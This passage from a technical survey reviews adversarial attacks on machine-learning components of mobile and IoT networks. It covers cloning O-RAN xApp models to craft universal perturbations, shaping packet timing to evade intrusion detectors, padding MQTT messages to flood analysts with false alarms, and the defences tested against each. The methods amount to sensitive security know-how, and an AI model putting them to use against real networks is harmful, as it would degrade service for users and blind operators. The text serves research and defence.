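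1. The controller requests data from the base station over an interface called E2, and the base station sends it.
2. A processing service converts the data into the form the model needs.
3. The service stores the result in a database.
4. The xApp reads the newest record through the Shared Data Layer (SDL), a programming interface that lets xApps read, write and modify stored data.
5. The xApp's model labels the record as clean or jammed, and the xApp passes the label on.
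6. The controller sends the base station a command. On a clean link, the base station packs data as densely as it can. On a jammed one, it adapts the density to the conditions, which keeps errors low.

The researchers built two versions of the xApp. One reads a spectrogram, an image of signal strength by frequency and time. The other reads four KPMs (signal quality, data rate, the share of data blocks that fail, and the data density in use) over 15 time windows, or 60 numbers. The whole loop took 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 with KPMs. The KPM version is closer to ordinary O-RAN practice. In the division of work the O-RAN Alliance favours, the radio unit does the low-level signal processing, so the raw samples needed for a spectrogram never reach the controller.

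The attack happens between steps 3 and 4, when a second xApp with write access replaces the stored record x with x + δ. The first xApp then reads the altered version. O-RAN's security rules require the controller to authenticate each xApp and limit its access by role, but a role with overly broad permissions still makes the attack possible.

*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) first tested falsified measurements on a simulated cellular network. Chiejina and colleagues then ran the attack over the air, with an attacker who knew the target model completely. They used the fast gradient sign method and a five-step version to make jammed records look clean. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the spectrogram model and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the KPM model. With the jammer on, the base station kept packing data densely, so throughput fell and more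 blocks failed.

The one-step attack hurt the network slightly more than the five-step one. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the extra time five steps take, which delays the change to the newest record. In a fast control loop, an attacker has to change the record before the other xApp reads it.

### Cloning a model by watching it

A malicious xApp would rarely know another supplier's model in full. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an attack for an application that can only observe its target and alter the target's input. In slides from July 2026, Gajjar and colleagues specify that the attacker cannot see the model's architecture, gradients or training data, and cannot query the model.

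The malicious application records the target's inputs and the decision it makes on each. To build a surrogate model, the attacker sets some of these pairs aside for validation, keeping the proportion of each decision the same in both sets, and trains several architectures on the rest. Training stops when a model no longer improves on the validation pairs. The attacker keeps the model that agrees with the target most often.

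For the spectrogram xApp, the researchers used 3,000 observed records, half of them with interference. Collecting that many at about two per second would take less than half an hour. But the attacker needs examples of both labels, so if nobody is already jamming the network, the attacker might have to run a jammer while the malicious xApp collects records.

The best copy, a large image-recognition network called DenseNet121, matched the xApp's output on 99.6% of records. The method uses no queries, so limiting them would not stop it.

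### One perturbation for every record

Using a surrogate to calculate a separate perturbation for each new record proved too slow. The near-real-time loop must finish within 1 second, but one gradient step took 1.4 seconds on MobileNetV2, the lighter surrogate, and 4 seconds on DenseNet121. The attacker would have missed 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNetV2 and 87.5% with DenseNet121.

Gajjar and colleagues instead prepared a *universal perturbation*, a single change u that misleads the model on most inputs. If C(x) is the model's label for input x, and S is the range of inputs the model normally receives, the attacker looks for a u such that

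‖u‖ ≤ ε and Pr over x from S of [ C(x + u) ≠ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − ζ

Here ζ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. With ζ = 0.2, for example, u must change the label of at least 80% of inputs.

The search starts with u = 0 and goes through the recorded inputs one at a time. If u already changes the surrogate's label for an input, the attacker moves on. If not, the attacker finds the smallest extra change r that does:

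minimise ‖r‖ such that C(x + u + r) ≠ C(x)

The attacker adds r to u, shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget ε, and continues until u misleads the surrogate on enough of the inputs. To force a particular wrong output t, the attacker replaces the condition with C(x + u + r) = t. The attacker computes u in advance, so during the attack the malicious xApp only adds u to each new record, which takes almost no time.

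A universal perturbation, reused across inputs, usually needs a larger budget than one computed for a single input, because a neural network's gradient differs from input to input and the perturbation has to be a compromise.

The time limit also depends on the equipment. Chiejina and colleagues ran a per-input attack inside the same kind of loop, using the target's own small model. An attacker with a compact surrogate or a faster processor might not need a universal perturbation.

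### Results for the interference classifier

The table shows the xApp's accuracy under attack. In the first row, the surrogate has the same architecture as the target, which is the best case for the attacker. Half the records contain interference, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the xApp | Universal, ε = 0.05 | Universal, ε = 0.2 | Universal, ε = 0.5 | Per-input, ε = 0.2 |
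|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's architecture | 98.9% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% | 5.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 99.3% | 92.7% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 93.3% | 76.4% | 50.3% |

The universal attack had little effect when it could change each pixel only slightly. With DenseNet121, the xApp was still right 99.4% of the time at ε = 0.05. Accuracy fell to 37.3% only at ε = 0.5, which allows any pixel to change by half its full range.

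Close agreement between surrogate and target did not guarantee a strong attack either. ResNet50 matched the xApp on 98.8% of records but produced the weakest universal perturbation at ε = 0.5, weaker even than that of a single-layer model that matched the xApp on only 62.3%. Two models can give the same labels on ordinary data and still respond differently to unusual changes. An attacker who can't test against the real xApp would not know which surrogate to use.

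For the live test, the researchers used MobileNetV2 because DenseNet121 had been too slow for per-input attacks. The universal perturbation kept the xApp from recognising the jammer, so the base station kept its fixed data density, and throughput fell as errors rose. The per-input attack was less consistent because the xApp sometimes read a record before the attacker had altered it. A universal perturbation made with DenseNet121 would have been just as quick to apply, so the live test may understate what the attack can do.

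Gajjar and colleagues also attacked a KPM version of the xApp. The surrogate's outputs matched the target's 97.7% of the time, and a universal perturbation again succeeded while changing the inputs less, on average, than per-input attacks did.

### Switching off cells at the busiest hour

The second target was a power-saving rApp. Many sites have a coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and smaller capacity cells, which add speed where demand is high. The rApp reads how much of each cell's radio capacity is in use, including at neighbouring sites, and chooses one of six actions: switching on or off the first capacity cell, the second, or both. The researchers trained and attacked the model on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes.

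Switching off two cells at rush hour slows everyone down, which is a much more serious error than wasting electricity by switching on an unneeded cell. The researchers therefore used the targeted version of the universal perturbation. The table gives its success rate with MobileNetV2, which was the best surrogate at the largest budget, and in the study's white-box comparison.

| ε | Chosen wrong action, MobileNetV2 | Any wrong action, MobileNetV2 | Chosen wrong action, white-box | Any wrong action, white-box |
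|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 15.4% |
| 0.1 | 14.6% | 25.2% | 18.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.2 | 11.4% | 34.6% | 41.2% | 66.4% |
| 0.3 | 20.9% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 79.2% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 90.0% | 78.6% | 95.3% |

A larger perturbation budget did not always make attacks more successful. With DenseNet121, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 1.7% at ε = 0.1 to zero at ε = 0.2. The researchers suggest that clipping the altered values to the permitted range removed part of the perturbation.

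The effect on users was measured by running the rApp on an emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which was already serving its own users, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly.

Speed matters less for the rApp than for the xApp, because readings arrive 15 minutes apart. A multi-step, per-input attack with DenseNet121 took just under 30 minutes for 500 records, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, one computer could prepare about 250 records between readings, which is enough for a small region. This attack also produced the chosen action more often than the universal perturbation did. The universal perturbation becomes useful when an rApp manages thousands of cells.

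### Whether anyone would notice

Chiejina and colleagues found that an altered spectrogram was visibly different at ε = 0.03. The universal attack needed an ε more than ten times as large to work reliably. Its average change, about 0.16 on the distance measure that Gajjar and colleagues used, was smaller than ε suggests but still substantial for an image.

Engineers can't inspect two spectrograms a second, so software would have to catch the change. A universal perturbation adds nearly the same pattern to every record, so comparing averages of a few hundred records from before and after the attack began could reveal it. A simpler check would compare the stored record with the original that the base station sent. Gajjar and colleagues tested neither check, and leave the perturbation's visibility and monitoring of the database to future work.

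Altered KPMs may also contradict each other. For example, a link with excellent signal quality should not lose a third of its data blocks. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes checking whether KPMs change plausibly over time and are consistent with each other. An attacker who knows the checks could try to pass them, but this would limit the changes they could make.

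*Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) describes a malicious xApp that replaces Latin letters in stored control messages with Cyrillic letters that look the same. An engineer reading the log would see nothing wrong, but because the characters have different codes, a model trained on the original text may no longer recognise the message.

### Two defences and two opposite results

Chiejina and colleagues tried defensive distillation, which depends on how a classifier turns its raw scores z into probabilities:

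Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is called the temperature. With scores of 4 and 0, T = 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while T = 10 gives 60% and 40%. A first model trains at a high temperature, and a second model of the same size learns from its softer probabilities as well as from the correct labels. The second model should then respond less sharply to small changes in its input.

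In the 2024 experiment, distillation restored accuracy to 96% for the spectrogram xApp and 98.3% for the KPM xApp, outperforming adversarial training. Gajjar and colleagues instead found adversarial training more effective. They counted an attack as successful once it pushed accuracy below 50%. Distillation raised the average change needed for a successful attack by 0.05, while adversarial training raised it by 0.16. Both defended xApps still failed once the change was large enough.

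Differences between the experiments could explain this. The 2024 adversarial training used perturbations of a single size, ε = 0.02, although the attacks went up to 0.1. Gajjar and colleagues trained on seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5, with seven attacked records for every clean one. Distillation works partly by weakening the gradients that an attacker would follow. Gajjar and colleagues think their attack got past distillation because it used the gradients of a surrogate model instead.

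The result for adversarial training may overstate its benefit, because the defender generated its training examples with the same surrogate that the attacker used. A real operator would not know which surrogate an attacker had chosen. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training was again the better defence overall, although distillation worked better at small budgets.

*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) puts the defence in a separate xApp, which looks for anomalies in the sequence of KPMs and combines the outputs of several models. One attack cut a detection xApp's accuracy from 92% to 16%, and another cut it to about 10%. The defence xApp raised accuracy to as much as 84% and 93%, respectively. Such a defence is easier to add to an existing controller than a retrained model from another supplier,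 but it also gives attackers another learned component to study.

### False reports from cells, phones and jammers

An attacker without write access to the database can still get false values into it by the normal route. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) considers a secure controller that receives false reports from either a compromised part of the base station or an intruder on the E2 link. Despite the paper's title, this is evasion rather than poisoning, because the model is already in use. The paper rates the potential harm as high for traffic steering (choosing which cell serves each phone) and energy saving, because one bad decision can affect many phones.

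*Rogue Cell* (2025) examines a network that several operators share. In its attack, APATE, a dishonest operator falsifies the measurements from its own cell so that the traffic-steering xApp sends more phones to that cell. The operator normally supplies these measurements, so the attack does not involve breaking in. In a simulated network of 6 cells and 50 phones, the average number of phones on the rogue cell rose from 4.27 to 10.61.

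The same study proposes a detector, MARRS, which learns how measurements across the network normally change together and flags a cell whose reports do not fit that pattern. It reached 99.2% accuracy, with a precision of 0.958 (about 1 alarm in 24 was false) and an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, of 0.978. If these figures describe one set of test records, roughly a fifth of the records were malicious and about 1% of the genuine ones set off an alarm. At that rate, a network where only one record in a thousand is malicious would have around nine false alarms for every real one. Operators also have to set the detector's response policies by hand.

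A phone can also supply false measurements. Habler and colleagues demonstrated an attack on traffic steering in which a malicious device alters its own signal, knowing only which cell serves it. An attacker could repeat this with many hijacked phones. Mayhoub and colleagues describe a proposed countermeasure in which one xApp rates each device's risk, a second looks for misbehaviour and an rApp coordinates the response.

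Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, simulated an attacker who had compromised neither the controller nor the phones. Phones measure and report the strength of each nearby cell's reference signal, and an xApp uses the reports to assign phones to cells. The attacker used a jammer to distort those measurements over the air, aiming to crowd as many phones as possible onto a few cells so that each phone got a small share of the capacity.

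The researchers judged the result by the coverage rate, the data rate that all but the slowest 5% of phones exceed. Across five layouts, each with 6 cells and 50 phones, the learned xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of a simple rule that connects each phone to its strongest cell. The attacks removed much of that advantage:

| Attack on the xApp | Loss in coverage rate |
|---|---|
| Direct change to the model's inputs, ε ≈ 0.06 | 48% |
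| Jamming, strongest case | Up to 25% |
| Jamming at 9 dB, white-box | About 13% |
| Jamming at 9 dB, surrogate model | About 10% |
| Jamming at 20 dB, 10 of 50 phones | 15% |
| Jamming at 20 dB, 20 of 50 phones | 22% |

The decibel figures compare the attacker's power at the phone with the phone's receiver noise. Jamming with a surrogate never eliminated the xApp's advantage over the simple rule, even at the highest power tested. Direct access to the model's inputs roughly doubled the damage and left the xApp performing worse than that rule.

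The attack was hard to see in the usual statistics because the network's total capacity stayed the same while its slowest users lost speed. When the researchers added noise to the measurements behind the simple rule, total capacity fell but the coverage rate rose, because the noise spread phones more evenly. The comparison was unequal because the rule received random noise, while the xApp received noise designed to mislead it.

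The simulation also gave the attacker a great deal of control by letting it change the table of signal strengths directly, with a separate value for each of the 300 pairs of cell and phone. A real jammer's signal would affect many of these readings together, and the study did not work out what the attacker would have to transmit.

As with pilot injection, encrypting the reports or running the xApp in protected memory would not help, but changing how the xApp was trained did. Adversarial training raised the coverage rate under attack by about 15%, but made no improvement at the highest power, 21 dB. A second method penalised the xApp during training whenever a small distortion changed the action it selected. This gave a similar gain, which held at 21 dB.

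### What an attacker gains by going through the model

An attacker who controls an xApp can often do harm without misleading any model, and so without needing a surrogate model or a perturbation budget. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) lists several such attacks. One component that manages connections to base stations used unencrypted web traffic, so a malicious xApp could intercept its messages or shut down base-station nodes. The xApp could also flood the controller's message router with requests, or distribute false routing tables that cut the other xApps off from each other. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites an attack that uses the controller to send users' traffic to a dead end.

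Even an attacker who can only write to the database has simpler options than cloning the model. To hide a jammer, a malicious xApp could copy an old, clean spectrogram over the new one. To shut a cell down, a malicious rApp could report that it is empty. With loads scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 allows a cell that is 80% busy to be reported as 30% busy, and a hand-written rule that switches off cells below 40% would make the same mistake as the model. Gajjar and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with other calculated perturbations, but not with replayed or invented records, so their experiments do not show that an attacker with this much freedom to alter the data needs to clone the model.

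Cloning the target model should help an attacker most when changes to the measurements must be small, but the universal attack mostly failed under that constraint. Attacks computed separately for each input did better. With a surrogate that shared the target's architecture, one gradient step at ε = 0.05 cut the interference classifier's accuracy to 54.8%. An attacker with a close copy and enough computing speed can therefore probably reduce accuracy more than crude falsification could within the same limit.

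Attackers can also use a model to trigger actions they have no permission to take. Dayaratne and colleagues describe a traffic-steering system with five xApps: one stores measurements, another predicts each phone's throughput, a third looks for anomalies, a fourth chooses the cell and a fifth sends the command. An application that may only edit measurements isn't allowed to move a phone to another cell, but it can cause the move by altering the data that the prediction xApp reads. A single false record can also cause errors in every application that reads it.

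Falsified measurements also make it harder to trace who is responsible. The harmful command comes from a legitimate application with valid credentials and looks like an ordinary mistake by its model. The operator might blame that application's supplier, or retrain the model and leave the malicious application in place. An investigator with the original measurements could still find the alteration.

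Falsified records can also affect an rApp for longer than an xApp. An rApp's decision can stand for minutes or hours, and the policies it sends to xApps can spread the error. The attacker can wait for the evening peak, alter a few records and stop before anyone investigates. An xApp receives a new record within a second, so the effect fades quickly and the attacker has to keep altering the data.

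An attacker can benefit from reading the controller's data without changing it. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes an outside customer who legitimately subscribes to the network's live analytics and passes them to a jammer. According to Gajjar and colleagues, simple rules based on this data let the jammer do about as much damage as one that transmits constantly, while using much less energy.

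The objection about write access is weak for the rogue operator, the dishonest phone or the jammer beside it, because none of them can flood the message router or edit the database. They influence the controller's decisions by misleading its applications. Tighter permissions for xApps would not keep out the misleading measurements, because the network needs measurements from every cell and phone it serves. An operator can compare reports from different sources, as MARRS does, and limit what an application may do with them, for example by capping how many cells it can switch off at once.

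## Network traffic shaped to mislead intrusion detectors and traffic classifiers

An attacker with write access to the controller's database can replace a measurement with any number. An attacker who has taken over a security camera to flood a website lacks that access. The IDS at the gateway computes its measurements from the packets the camera sends, so the attacker can change those measurements only by sending different packets, which must still carry out the flood.

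### From packets to flow features

Most learned detectors do not judge packets one at a time. A program called a flow exporter groups packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol into a *flow*, such as one download or one connection attempt, and summarises each flow as a row of numbers. A classifier then scores the row. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort 13 common flow features by how much control the sender has over them:

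| Sender's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect, through the first group | Total packets, total bytes, and packets per second (overall, sent and received) |
| None | Packets received, bytes received, protocol, source port, destination port |

Suppose a device sends 10 packets, one per second, and gets no reply. The flow lasts 9 seconds, at a rate of 10 / 9 = 1.11 packets per second. If the attacker waits 1.1 seconds between packets, the duration rises to 9.9 seconds and the rate drops to 1.01. With the number of packets fixed, the attacker cannot lengthen the flow without lowering its rate. The gradient step against the three-feature detector earlier in this report changed each feature independently, which real traffic may not allow.

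### Altered records that no device could send

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attack methods ignore such limits. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, a 2009 dataset of labelled connections, and used seven published methods to alter its hostile records. They then checked the results against four rules:

- Each record has exactly one protocol: TCP, UDP or ICMP.
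- The service, such as remote login or email, is one that runs over that protocol.
- The flag that describes the state of the connection is possible for that protocol.
- Yes-or-no features are either 0 or 1.

Depending on the method, up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. For example, no attacker could send traffic that combines UDP with a TCP-only service, even though a detector might well misclassify such a record.

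The researchers also tested the altered records on other detectors. The table shows the severity of the attacks before and after invalid records were removed. Severity is the study's percentage measure of an attack's effect on a detector. The first two methods change every feature. The saliency-map attack changes only the few features that influence the output most, and the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works.

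| Detector | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Saliency map | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36% → 2% | 54% → 2% | 36% → 26% | 36% → 26% |
| Random forest | 42% → 4% | 48% → 4% | 42% → 4% | 39% → 31% |
| Nearest neighbours | 36% → under 1% | 38% → under 1% | 35% → 44% | 35% → 26% |
| Convolutional network | 23% → under 1% | 54% → under 1% | 24% → 10% | 9% → 2% |

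The methods that change everything at once lost nearly all their effect, while the more selective ones kept much of theirs against several detectors. This result casts doubt on many published success rates, but not on evasion itself. The 80.3% figure is the worst case among the methods, not an average.

The four rules are fairly lenient. They do not check arithmetic such as rate = packets / duration, so a stricter filter would probably reject more records. Even a record that passes every check only describes traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that one family of timing attacks became less effective after the researchers saved the altered traffic as packet files and extracted the features again.

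### Moving hostile flows towards the harmless average

Filtering shows how badly these methods do when they ignore the rules. An attacker can instead follow the rules from the start. Debicha and colleagues consider an outsider who never sees or queries the target IDS. The outsider gathers public information about the network, sets up similar IoT devices, records their traffic and trains a surrogate model on it. The attack then moves each hostile flow towards the average harmless one. In outline, for each feature under the sender's direct control:

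new value = old value + c × t × (harmless average − old value)

Here c is a small constant and t is the attempt number, from 1 to 10. If c = 0.05, a hostile flow lasts 2 seconds and harmless flows average 12 seconds, the first attempt stretches the hostile flow to 2.5 seconds and the second to 3. In each attempt, the algorithm tries all seven combinations of duration, packet count and byte count, starting with duration alone. It limits each value to a valid range and stops when the surrogate labels the flow harmless. The attacker can then produce the new values by delaying packets, adding or withholding some, or padding their contents.

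The researchers tested the attack on BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, two datasets from a laboratory network at UNSW Canberra. Every detector scored above 90% before the attack. For distributed floods, the detection rate of XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For traffic from hidden remote access to a hacked machine, every model's detection rate fell from over 90% to under 10%.

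The changes take the attacker little effort. On ToN-IoT, they altered the duration by an average of 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the type of attack, and took less than 2 seconds per flow to calculate. Most of the effort would go into building an imitation of the victim's network, a step the experiment skipped by splitting each dataset in half and giving the attacker one half. Both sides therefore trained their models on data from the same devices on the same network, and the models' scores differed by about 1% at most. A real outsider's surrogate would probably be less accurate, so these results are close to a best case for the attacker. The tests also measured only detection and not damage, which falls when a flood sends packets more slowly.

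Debicha and colleagues defend the IDS by putting a filter in front of it. The filter contains 13 small detectors, one for each feature, trained to tell altered flows from unaltered ones. It combines their decisions, giving more weight to the detectors that caught more altered flows in testing. The table shows average detection rates against four surrogate models, using the better of two ways to combine the decisions.

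| Defender's model | Under attack, no filter | Under attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

The filter raised detection by 10 to 19 percentage points, but the IDS still missed between a quarter and over a third of the altered attacks. Processing took about 2.3 times as long as with a single classifier. With the other way of combining decisions, the filter lowered a decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39% in one pairing. The weighting is also risky, because a small detector that labelled every flow as altered would catch all the altered ones and so receive the highest weight.

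### An outsider who cannot see the model

5G researchers had already considered attackers who control only their own traffic. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) objected in *Wild Networks* that earlier studies assumed attackers either had full knowledge of a model or could query it and read its answers. In a mobile network, either would normally require breaking into the operator's systems.

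One proposed threat model is a *myopic* attacker, who owns ordinary devices with valid subscriptions. This attacker can guess some of the features a model uses but does not know the model, its training data or its output. Watching how the network reacts does not help much, because the network combines the model's output with information about other devices before it acts. The attacker can only change what their own devices send and hope that it works.

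One of the paper's six case studies examined a traffic classifier that an operator might use to allocate network capacity. A random forest separated active use, such as web browsing, from background traffic, such as automatic update checks. The attacker controlled six devices, about 5% of the hosts inside the network, and made them send extra packets or junk data. The classifier became slightly less accurate for three of the devices and much less accurate for the other three, and defensive distillation did not help. A myopic attacker would not know in advance which devices would work, but could cheaply add more.

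Another case study involved a model that predicts the quality of a phone's radio channel. Sending only extra packets or only extra bytes had no effect, but false signal-strength values made the predictions much less accurate. Removing the falsified feature from the model stopped the attack and barely affected normal accuracy.

*Wild Networks* also recommends that researchers testing such attacks on public data change the raw packets within the protocol's limits and then extract all the features again. In the traffic-classifier case, the extra packets also changed the flow's duration and the number of bytes the server sent back. Debicha and colleagues treat the bytes received as fixed, which is only approximately true when the server answers the extra packets.

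Later work has made outsiders more capable. Debicha and colleagues added a surrogate model, while Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, found an attack that needs neither a surrogate nor queries. It exploits the fixed time windows in which many detectors count packets. With one-second windows, packets sent at 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.30 and 1.60 seconds give counts of four and two. Delaying only the fourth packet by 0.05 seconds, with no other changes, makes the counts three and three.

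The attack moves a packet across the nearest window boundary only if the shift is within the flow's normal timing variation. The attacker has to guess the window length, but common feature-extraction tools use only a few default values. Ennaji and colleagues tested three types of detector on two industrial datasets and found that the attack reduced detection only for flows with enough packets to redistribute. An attack that queried the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries per window, which an operator can log or limit. *Wild Networks* likewise concludes that attackers who know less do less damage but can launch attacks much more easily.

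### An intrusion detector inside an open RAN

An IDS can also run as an xApp and look for floods in KPMs instead of flow features. Dias, Silva and colleagues presented an attack on such a detector in *Ataque Adversarial de Evasão a Sistema de Detecção de Intrusão* at a Brazilian security conference in 2025, using data from a real 5G test network. Compromised devices send the flood, while a malicious xApp with white-box knowledge changes the stored KPMs before the IDS reads them. The attacker does not alter the flood traffic, so there are no modified packets to keep valid.

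The attack therefore depends on access to the controller's database. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* considers such access plausible and cites a study in which the O-RAN Alliance's security group noted that such databases lack robust authentication.

The detector was a recurrent neural network, which looks for patterns over time. Its data were 62,495 records from one 5G device, 11% of them from floods. It caught 99% of the floods when the KPMs were unaltered, but the altered KPMs evaded 94.66% of detections. Dias and colleagues then tried cutting the model's inputs from ten features to three, using adversarial training, and combining the two. The table shows how each defence affected normal performance. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the detector flags.

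| Defence | Floods detected, no evasion | False-alarm rate | Time per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0.34% | 2 minutes |
| Fewer features | 98.4% | 1.31% | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 0.33% | 88 minutes |
| Both | 98.8% | 4.18% | 87 minutes |

The defences reduced evasion by up to 98.45%. Combining adversarial training with feature removal resisted evasion best but raised the false-alarm rate twelvefold, which the paper treats as harmless to the detector's operation. Adversarial training alone resisted evasion better than feature removal alone and caused no extra false alarms, so it may be the better choice for a busy network. The longer training time matters less because the model can be retrained outside the controller's one-second loop.

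### Making harmless traffic look hostile

On a network that carries one million harmless flows a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 alerts, and a rate of 5% produces 50,000. At 30 seconds per alert, one analyst can check 1,000 alerts in a little over eight hours, but checking 50,000 in that time would take 50 analysts. An attacker who can raise the false-alarm rate may not need to evade the intrusion detector, because analysts may not reach the genuine alert in time.

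*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind on MQTT, a simple messaging protocol that many industrial devices use. A sensor publishes each reading under a topic name, such as its building, floor and sensor number, and a server passes it to subscribers. The attacker takes over one sensor and adds spaces after the readings, which stay correct, and up to three spaces to the topic names. The server accepts the new names because its access rules commonly let a device publish under any name at the right level, such as any sensor on the third floor.

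The researchers sent 83,016 of these messages to a standard MQTT server in a laboratory. They ran the recorded traffic through four published detectors, all of which had correctly classified every ordinary message in their test data. Three labelled every padded message as an attack, and the fourth did so for 80.19%. The attacker needed no queries, gradients or surrogate model. Even a detector that used no MQTT features failed, because the padding also changes the length of the TCP data that carries the message.

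Padding may not be the whole explanation, because the ordinary messages came from Edge-IIoTset, the public dataset used to train the detectors, while the padded ones came from a different network. Unpadded messages from the laboratory would have been a fairer comparison. When the researchers analysed the detector with the 80.19% result, message length had the most influence on its errors, which supports their explanation. But the TCP checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, was also influential. It is almost useless for telling whether traffic is hostile, so the detector had probably learned a coincidence in its training data.

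Ahsan and Liu also simulated the effect on a team that can check 120 alerts an hour. Over a day, the total waiting time of genuine alerts rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours, which is only about three seconds more for each of the roughly 2,500 genuine alerts. However, the simulation kept the total number of alerts fixed, so false alerts replaced genuine ones instead of adding to them. In the scenario it was based on, each device sends one message per second. At a success rate of 80%, a single compromised device would trigger about 2,900 alerts an hour, 24 times what the team can check. The damage would then depend mainly on whether the IDS groups repeated alerts from the same device, which the simulation did not model.

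Adversarial training enabled all four detectors to recognise the padded messages, but it lowered one detector's overall accuracy to about 52%. For the detector the researchers studied most closely, overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, but results for individual attack types changed much more. Correct identification of SQL injection, a type of database attack, fell from 92% to 19%, and that of port scans fell from 51% to zero. The detector mostly misclassified these as other attacks, so it would still raise an alarm, but analysts might look for the wrong cause.

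### What public datasets can show about live networks

Public datasets let researchers test different attacks and defences on the same traffic. Researchers can use them to show that a weakness exists and to check whether it remains when the altered traffic has to be valid. Datasets that include the original packets are much more useful for this than tables of precomputed features, because researchers can change the packets and recompute the features.

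Intrusion-detection datasets such as Edge-IIoTset are a poor guide to what share of alerts would be genuine on a live network, because they contain far too many attacks. About 27% of the records in Edge-IIoTset are hostile. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of its alerts on that dataset would be genuine. On a network with 100 hostile flows among a million harmless ones, it would raise 99 genuine alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only 9% would be genuine.

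A detector can also learn false rules from gaps in its training data. MQTT accounts for about 20% of the harmless packets in Edge-IIoTset but does not appear in any of its 14 attack types. A detector trained on this dataset can score perfectly on ordinary MQTT messages without learning how a hostile one would differ. NSL-KDD contains no MQTT features, and its age makes it weak evidence about current IoT networks, though Grini and colleagues present their results as relevant to IoT.

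For mobile networks, the match is often worse. Dias and colleagues recorded their own data because the public flood datasets did not come from an open RAN and do not represent one accurately. Their data fits the setting better, but it comes from a single device sending one type of flood, so it cannot show how well the detector would work in a busy cell.

Some weaknesses come from how researchers use the data. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that keep learning from new traffic. After adversarial training, the two best lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy under attack. But the tests reused records that the detectors had already learned from, and the attack did not keep the features consistent with each other. It also tried changes one at a time and discarded any that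 did not mislead the detector on their own, so it could not find small changes that work only in combination. The researchers warn that the result does not prove resistance to stronger attacks. The next section covers how attackers can corrupt detectors that keep learning.

The evidence therefore shows that learned detectors can fail when a sender makes small, valid changes to its traffic, but not how often they would fail on a particular operator's network. Estimating that would require a test in which the altered packets cross a network the detector was not trained on, the operator's own software extracts the features, and someone checks that the attack still causes damage. Apruzzese and colleagues could not run such a test in 2022 because confidentiality agreements covered the operators' systems and no 5G equipment with learned components was available for research.

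## Poisoned training data and poisoned model updates

An evasion attack lasts only while the attacker keeps changing the model's inputs. Poisoning changes the model itself, so the errors continue after the attacker has left, until someone retrains the model on clean data.

Attackers can often poison a model without breaking into anything, because the model is trained on logs of ordinary network use, such as phones connecting to cells, sensors sending readings and customers filling in web forms. Every user therefore contributes a small part of the training data. The model's decisions then change how the network serves its users, which affects the logs used to retrain it.

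Suppose an IDS flags any device that sends over 20% more traffic than in the previous month, and relearns each device's normal level every month. A compromised camera that sends 15% more each month never sets off an alarm, but after a year it sends more than five times as much (1.15¹² ≈ 5.35). Comparing the camera's traffic with its level a year earlier would expose it, but would also flag devices whose legitimate use had grown. The IDS retrains every month to avoid those false alarms.

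### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

An attacker who wants *general degradation* tries to make the model wrong about as many inputs as possible. The operator can usually see this in an ordinary accuracy test and go back to an older version of the model.

A *targeted error* affects only one kind of input, such as a particular attack that the poisoned model accepts as harmless. Average accuracy barely changes, so the operator has to test that kind of input to find the fault. A backdoor is even harder to find because only the attacker knows what triggers it.

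### Fifty subscribers who jump between cells

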